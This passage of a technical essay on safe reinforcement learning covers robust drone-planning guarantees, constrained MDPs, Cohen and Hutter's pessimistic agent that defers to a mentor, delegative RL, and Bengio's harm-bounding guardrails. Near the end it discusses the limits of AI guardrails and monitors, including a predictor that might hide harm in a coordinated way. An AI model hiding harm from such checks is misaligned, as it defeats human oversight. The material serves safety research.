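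### Wide intervals and risky shortcuts

A policy can have a very low guarantee and still work well. The 2021 study also tested a simpler docking problem, with these results under strong disturbances:

| Samples | Guaranteed success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19% | 59% |
| 100 | 36% | 63% |
| 400 | 52% | 59% |
| 1,600 | 62% | 65% |

The guarantee more than tripled while actual performance barely changed, so most of the early shortfall came from a lack of data rather than danger.

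Wide intervals can also change which route the drone takes. Suppose 8% of the sampled gusts would crash a drone in the gap. A detour takes ten moves, and none of the samples shows a crash on any of them. If the planner uses the formula above with $\beta=0.01$ but treats unseen outcomes as possible crashes, the guarantees are:

| Samples | Gap | Ten-move detour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58% | 3% |
| 100 | 77% | 37% |
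| 400 | 85% | 75% |
| 3,200 | 90% | 96% |

With 400 samples or fewer, the robust policy chooses the gap, where crashes are known to happen, over a detour with no recorded crashes. Each move on the detour adds a chance of crashing that the data can't yet rule out, and with 25 samples that chance is as high as 29% per move. As with the contamination set, when every move might cause a crash, the robust policy prefers the route with fewer moves.

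*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) later tested the interval method on the drone problem and found that it produced low guarantees and worse policies when data were scarce. The test used 50 recordings of the wind with 64 gusts each, again 3,200 gusts in total. The average guarantee was only 38%, about half the earlier figure, though this time the drone started from a different place and the confidence was 99.2% for the whole model.

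Their alternative uses the interval model only to suggest a policy. It plans from one recording, tests the policy on the others, adds a recording on which the policy fails, and plans again. It stops when the policy succeeds on every recording it hasn't used for planning. The fewer recordings it uses for planning, the higher the guarantee. With the same 50 recordings, the average guarantee was above 64%. The intervals don't have to contain the true probabilities, because the guarantee comes from the tests, not from a worst case over models.

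In *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) still compute the worst case but tighten the earlier intervals, which they call very loose. They use a classical formula that amounts to replacing $\beta/(2N)$ with $\beta/2$. For an outcome that never occurs in 3,200 samples, this lowers the upper limit on its probability from 0.42% to 0.17%.

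### When the samples come from different weather

All these guarantees assume that the wind in flight has the same distribution as the wind in the samples. If an operator records gusts on calm days and flies in a storm, the intervals describe the wrong wind. Collecting more calm-day data makes this worse, because the intervals shrink around the wrong values and the computed worst-case chance of a crash on the narrow path falls.

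The interval method also assumes that each gust is independent of the last, but a strong gust may make another more likely. In the four-state example, the drone tries again after the wind holds it back, and the calculation assumes the second attempt is no more dangerous than the first. The method based on whole recordings can handle this dependence, because each recording keeps its gusts in their original order.

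Wind samples also cannot correct an error about the drone itself. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) tested this with a drone whose mass could be 0.75 to 1.25 times its assumed value. The test used 20,000 noise samples and almost no wind, so that the mass was the main source of uncertainty. When the true mass was 0.75 times the assumed value, a planner that ignored this uncertainty failed to bring the drone safely to its goal, while one that included the range of masses in its intervals succeeded.

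### Earning a reward under a limit on cost

Reach-avoid planning ignores everything except success, so a drone may take a very long route for a tiny gain in safety. Robust constrained learning, which Zhang and colleagues used for their racing car, keeps the reward and adds a limit on a separate cost:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J(\pi,P)\le d.$$

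Here $J$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. Suppose the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so that $J$ is the failure probability. A headwind slows the drone's deliveries but makes it easier to control, and a tailwind does the opposite:

| Route | Return, headwind | Crash risk, headwind | Return, tailwind | Crash risk, tailwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 60 | 1% | 90 | 6% |
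| Detour | 40 | 0.5% | 70 | 2% |

The headwind is the worst model for return, but crashes are most likely in the tailwind. A 3% limit on crash risk rules out the gap because of the tailwind, so the drone takes the detour. The detour has a guaranteed return of 40 and a crash risk of at most 2%, whichever wind blows. As with the safety level, raising the reward for the gap doesn't change the drone's choice.

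*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines these two worst cases separately. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a single model for both, normally the one with the lowest return. In the example, that means checking the crash limit only in the headwind. The gap then meets the limit with a 1% risk, and the drone takes it despite the 6% risk in a tailwind. The paper also allows the designer to use the model with the highest cost. That rules out the gap, but gives a return of 70 for the detour when the drone might earn only 40.

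A penalty for crashes has a similar effect to using a single model, because Nature must then choose one wind that minimises reward minus penalty. A limit on crash risk lets the designer control return and risk separately. But it doesn't penalise any risk below the limit, so the drone would take a 2.9% risk of a crash for a slightly higher return.

### When no policy meets the limit

If the limit in the example is 1%, both routes exceed it. A drone on the ground can still meet the limit by staying there, for a return of 0, but a drone already in the air may have no way to meet it. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) defines the feasible policies as those whose worst-case costs are all within their limits. If no policy is feasible, the problem has no solution, and the definition doesn't specify what the drone should do.

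The designer therefore needs a fallback, such as choosing the policy with the lowest worst-case crash risk, which here is the detour. Some algorithms automatically end up near this choice. They subtract a penalty for exceeding the limit and increase the penalty for as long as the policy exceeds it. If every policy exceeds the limit, the penalty keeps growing until it outweighs the reward.

Replanning in mid-flight can also make a risk limit impossible to meet. Suppose a route has a 10% chance of a gust that leaves the drone beside a wall, where its risk of a crash is 20% whatever it does. The route's total crash risk at take-off is 2%, which is within a limit of 3%. But if the gust comes and the drone replans with the same 3% limit, no policy can meet it.

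Badings and colleagues compute the best success probability under both the most favourable model and the worst one, to tell whether the danger or a lack of data keeps it below the required threshold. If it falls short even under the most favourable model, their program reports that the problem can't be solved. If it falls short only under the worst model, the program collects more samples and tries again.

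### What the cost has to count

The limit above applied directly to crashes only because the cost counted nothing else. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for a traffic violation or a collision. Suppose a violation costs 1, a collision costs 100, and the limit on the expected cost is 5 per trip. A car then meets the limit if it breaks five traffic rules on every trip but never crashes, or if it obeys every rule but crashes on 5% of its trips.

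If no cost is negative and a failure always adds at least $c$ to the total, then $c\,F(\pi,P)\le J(\pi,P)\le d$ under every model, and therefore

$$\bar F(\pi)\le\frac{d}{c}.$$

For the car, this gives a bound of 5%. If a collision had the same cost as a traffic violation, the bound would be 500%, which wouldn't limit the chance of a crash. If the cost counted only speeding, a car could stay within the cost limit and still crash on every trip. Discounting also weakens this bound, as it did the bounds on the cliff route.

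A limit on the expected cost also treats a small, certain cost like a large, rare one. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings and colleagues describe an alternative that limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs. Over the worst 5% of trips, the average cost is 5 for the car that breaks traffic rules and 100 for the car that crashes. A limit of 10 therefore allows the first car and rules out the second. It also caps the chance of a collision at 0.5%, because a higher chance would push the average above 10 even if the car broke no other rules.

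## A pessimistic agent with a mentor: acting when the worst case offers nothing

A drone in mid-flight may have no policy that meets its crash limit, and under some ambiguity sets every policy has the same worst case. In either case, an agent with a mentor can let the mentor choose. Cohen and Hutter designed a pessimistic agent around this option, after objecting that agents using robust methods have to observe failures before they can avoid them.

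### A set of models that grows with β

The agent starts with a list of world-models, possibly infinite, and a prior probability for each. A world-model predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history, so the agent never has to see the same state twice. After every step, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then adds models to its ambiguity set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. It follows the deterministic policy with the highest worst-case return over this set. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter multiply the return by $1-\gamma$ to keep it in the same range.

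Suppose a delivery robot has four models and three routes, with these returns:

| Model | Probability | Usual road | Short cut | New bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice depends on β:

| β | Models in the set | Worst case: road, short cut, bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | Bridge |
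| 80% | 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 | Short cut |
| 90% | 1 to 3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | Usual road |
| 96% | All four | 0, 0, 0 | Ask the mentor |

The agent's definition has Nature pick one model for the whole future, so the set of models isn't rectangular. But the planning algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix takes a new minimum at every step. This lets Nature switch between models, so the algorithm may be more pessimistic than the agent it approximates.

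### When the agent asks for help

In the last row, the best worst-case return is 0. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition, and when it holds, the agent lets the mentor choose.

The agent also asks for help at random, because pessimism discourages exploration and the mentor can explore on its behalf. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the return of following that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if that return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random positive number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. At β = 90% the robot's worst-case return is 0.4. If it is sure that the mentor would take the bridge, it defers with probability 25% when it draws model 1 and 20% when it draws model 3, or 17% overall.

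The zero condition is sensitive to near-ties. If model 4 gave 0.01 for the bridge, a robot with β = 96% would no longer meet the condition, and its robust policy would be to cross the bridge. Even if it knew the mentor would take the usual road, it would ask for help only about 23% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall below some positive floor. The agent considers a reward of 0 possible but never receives one. As it learns, its worst-case return approaches the true return of its policy, which is at least the floor, so the zero condition occurs only finitely often. Without the floor, the agent might defer forever in a world where the rewards really were 0. A designer can create the floor by rescaling the rewards to run from 0.01 to 1.

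With these rules, the probability of asking for help tends to 0, and the agent's return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Neither result specifies how long this takes.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

Let $E$ be an event that a program can recognise quickly enough from the history and the agent's next action. The theorem limits the probability that the agent itself ever causes $E$ for the first time:

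$$\Pr[\text{the agent causes }E\text{ first}]\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the true model, and $\mu_E$ is a doctored copy that agrees with it until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The prior probability of this copy is $w(\mu_E)$. (Cohen and Hutter write the denominator as a product of two numbers, which comes to the same thing.)

The proof has four steps:

1. The list of models is broad enough to contain $\mu_E$, because a program can run the true model and check for $E$ as it goes.
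2. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions. No observation can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed.
3. Evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$, and the same limit applies to $\mu_E$ until $E$ happens.
4. The models outside the ambiguity set have a total probability below $1-\beta$. As long as $\mu_E$ has more than that, it is in the set, and any policy whose next action causes $E$ has a worst-case return of 0. The agent therefore takes another action if one has a positive worst-case return, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

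If $w(\mu_E)$ is 2% and β is 99.9%, the doctored copy drops out of the set only if its probability falls to a twentieth of its starting value. The chance that this ever happens during the agent's life is at most 5%.

On the cliff route, the bounds on failure required a designer to put the loss into the reward. Here the true reward may not fall at all after $E$, and nobody has to describe $E$ in advance. The doctored copy supplies the penalty, much as a failure state worth zero would, but the agent has such a copy for every event in a very large class.

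It follows that with β high enough, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can check this quickly. Averaging over models doesn't give the same protection. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that has to stay close to a Bayesian imitation of trusted people, much as developers keep a fine-tuned language model close to its base model. After an unprecedented event, the imitator gives some probability to people behaving in a simple but unfamiliar way. The agent can then follow a nearly reward-maximising policy with little penalty, even if the people would never do so. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but it is intractable, so they couldn't test it.

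### Which assumptions carry the result

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true model is on the agent's list. Their performance results depend on this assumption, but the safety result often doesn't. Suppose every model on the list has a doctored copy with 1% of its prior probability. Until $E$ happens, each copy stays at 1% of its original's probability, so all the copies together hold about 0.99% of the agent's belief, whatever the true model is. At β = 99.1%, the excluded models together hold less than 0.9%, so at least one copy must be in the set. An action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case return of 0, and the agent never takes it. This argument requires only that some model on the list still fits the observations.

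How the world works matters again if the event is defined in terms of it. A program can recognise "the robot leaves the marked road" without that knowledge, but to recognise "the robot takes a step with more than a 1% chance of a fall", it has to calculate the true chance.

Both versions need a high enough β, and the designer can't easily tell how high that is. If the prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its program, and describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits, the doctored copy gets about a millionth of the original's probability. β then has to be at least 99.9999%. Training can't lower this threshold, because the ratio of the two probabilities stays fixed until $E$ happens.

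The restriction to deterministic policies also matters. A policy that chose at random between a safe action and one that causes $E$ could have a positive return even under the doctored copy, so the agent might choose it.

Unlimited computation matters because it allows a list of models long enough to protect against unforeseen disasters. A practical agent might work with a few hundred models. It would still avoid $E$ if they included doctored copies for $E$, but then a person or program must have identified $E$ in advance.

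Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to drop the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Its hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions, and the agent maximises the worst-case expected return over a set without assigning probabilities within it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version, which had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents. But this version handles only problems without states, so nothing in the tests could trap the agent.

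### Disasters that the theorem allows

The theorem covers actions that cause $E$, but chance can also cause a disaster. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of slipping when it takes a step along a cliff, and $E$ is the robot lying at the bottom. Under the doctored copy, the step lowers the return by roughly 5%, which a slightly higher reward can outweigh. If the robot slips, every next action belongs to $E$, so the zero condition applies and the mentor takes over. The theorem still holds, because the mentor formally takes the action that completes $E$.

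To rule out the risky step, $E$ has to be the event of taking it, which the theorem also covers if β is high enough. With a limit of 1% per step, the robot could still take many steps with a risk of 0.9% each. To rule that out, $E$ could be the event that the total risk so far exceeds 1%. The designer doesn't have to write down either event, but a more complicated event usually needs a higher β.

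The agent can also bring a disaster close before deferring to the mentor. Suppose one road gives a reward of 1 per step for thirty steps, after which every action causes $E$, while staying put gives 0.2 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the road is worth 0.26 under the doctored copy and staying put is worth 0.2. If no other model in the set is worse for the road, the agent takes it and asks the mentor what to do thirty steps later. A higher β could prevent this by adding a model in which the reward stops as soon as the agent enters the road.

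The mentor has to be safe in the situations that the agent creates, not just in those a mentor would normally get into. In a harmless example from Cohen and Hutter, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. If the mentor made every choice, an observer would probably never become 99% sure that the choices favour heads. But the agent learns to prefer heads, and Cohen and Hutter prove that the observer is then certain to become 99% sure eventually, whatever β is. By their main theorem, when β is high enough, the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer.

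The protection against $E$ ends once $E$ has happened. If the mentor has driven off the marked road once, the doctored copy's prediction of zero reward has proved wrong, so the agent has no special reason to avoid driving off the road too, even if the mentor was lucky.

### The price of more pessimism

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new kind of accident will also avoid new kinds of rescue, unless the mentor has carried one out first.

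A more pessimistic agent also waits longer before it acts for itself. Suppose it gives 90% to the true model and spreads the other 10% over models in which all reward stops on some future day, with probability $0.1/(n(n+1))$ for day $n$. Each day with a reward rules out one of these models, but the next one replaces it in the ambiguity set, so the worst-case return stays at 0. The agent defers to the mentor until the total probability of the remaining models falls below $1-\beta$. At β = 99.9% this takes about 110 days. At 99.9999%, the level needed for the event with 20 extra bits, it takes about 300 years.

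A different prior would give different figures, but the conflict is general. In a February 2020 post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting and would be less likely to surpass its mentor. The paper argues informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could still do much better than people, because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain. That is plausible, but 99% pessimism may be far too low to prevent the disasters that matter.

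### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes stronger assumptions about the human advisor and gets a stronger result. It assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, meaning a state that permanently lowers the achievable return, and always has at least some small probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 per step and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. No algorithm can do well in both cases without help. If the agent lets the mentor press once, it learns which button is safe.

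Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor. It draws one at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The agent permanently discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, which creates a small risk of discarding the true one.

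Kosoy also takes a worst case over plausible models, but applies it to the safety of an action rather than to the return. A high reward therefore can't lead the agent to risk a trap. Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, that shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound falls by a factor of 10 and the agent delegates about 10 times as often. The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses $N$, at least as fast as $N^{1.5}$, so it is useful only when there are few hypotheses or the horizon is very long.

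Cohen and Hutter give no comparable limit on regret. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that an agent that has already ruined everything can pass this test, because the mentor could do no better from there. They instead compare the agent with a mentor on a separate run from the same initial state.

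Plaut and colleagues also allow infinitely many states. Their agent assumes that what it learned in one state roughly applies in similar states, rather than working from a list of models, and it asks for help when the current state is unlike any it has seen. Both its average regret and its rate of asking tend to 0, but slowly if the state space has many dimensions. With ten dimensions, the upper bound on total regret grows as $T^{21/22}$ over $T$ steps, so halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

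Sometimes no mentor is available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, the agent can either abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy whose losses have no limit. If it always follows the policy on the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, its expected regret can be infinite. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can safely learn when to act. The paper's cautious algorithm tries the policy only in fairly familiar situations. This works for a machine that can safely switch itself off, but not for a drone in flight, which cannot.

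### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider the worst-case probability of harm rather than the worst-case return. They compute the probability that an action causes harm under each plausible hypothesis and block the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a threshold.

A hypothesis counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and all the more probable ones. For the delivery robot's four models, with invented chances of harm on the bridge, this gives:

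| Model | Probability | Plausible if α is at most | Chance of harm on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.29 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.11 | 2% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.05 | 100% |

At α = 0.5 the highest chance of harm is 1%, at α = 0.2 it is 20%, and at α = 0.04 it is 100%. The average over all four models is about 11%.

If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true chance of harm never exceeds the computed maximum. The proof uses the same fact as Cohen and Hutter's, that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. Unlike their result, this one requires that the true hypothesis be on the list and that somebody define harm. In return, the limit covers harm that happens by chance and harm that has happened before.

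One experiment tested the method on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one based on the average chance of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the maximum to the average.

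Small risks add up, as with the Mars rover's safety level. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because each trial could last for 25 actions.

The agent can still be too cautious, because a simple hypothesis may predict that a harmless action will cause harm, no matter how much data the agent has. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

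Bengio's wider proposal is a "Scientist AI", which makes predictions but has no goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for other systems. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such a guardrail can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. It also argues that if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the AI it checks, there is no clear reason to use the untrusted AI at all.

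The latest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining. The system withholds an output if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. This helps when every option may lead to disaster. Under model 4, the robot comes to harm even if it stays at home, so a limit on the highest chance of harm across the models would rule out every option, including staying. If staying is safe under the other three models, its average chance of harm is 5%, against 11% for the bridge, so the comparison still favours staying.

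However, the predictor now approximates an average over hypotheses instead of taking the maximum. The 2026 safety argument mainly addresses whether training might produce a predictor that hides harm in a coordinated way, and it doesn't cover errors caused by a lack of data. An honest predictor may still let a dangerous action through if the data contain no sign of the hazard.
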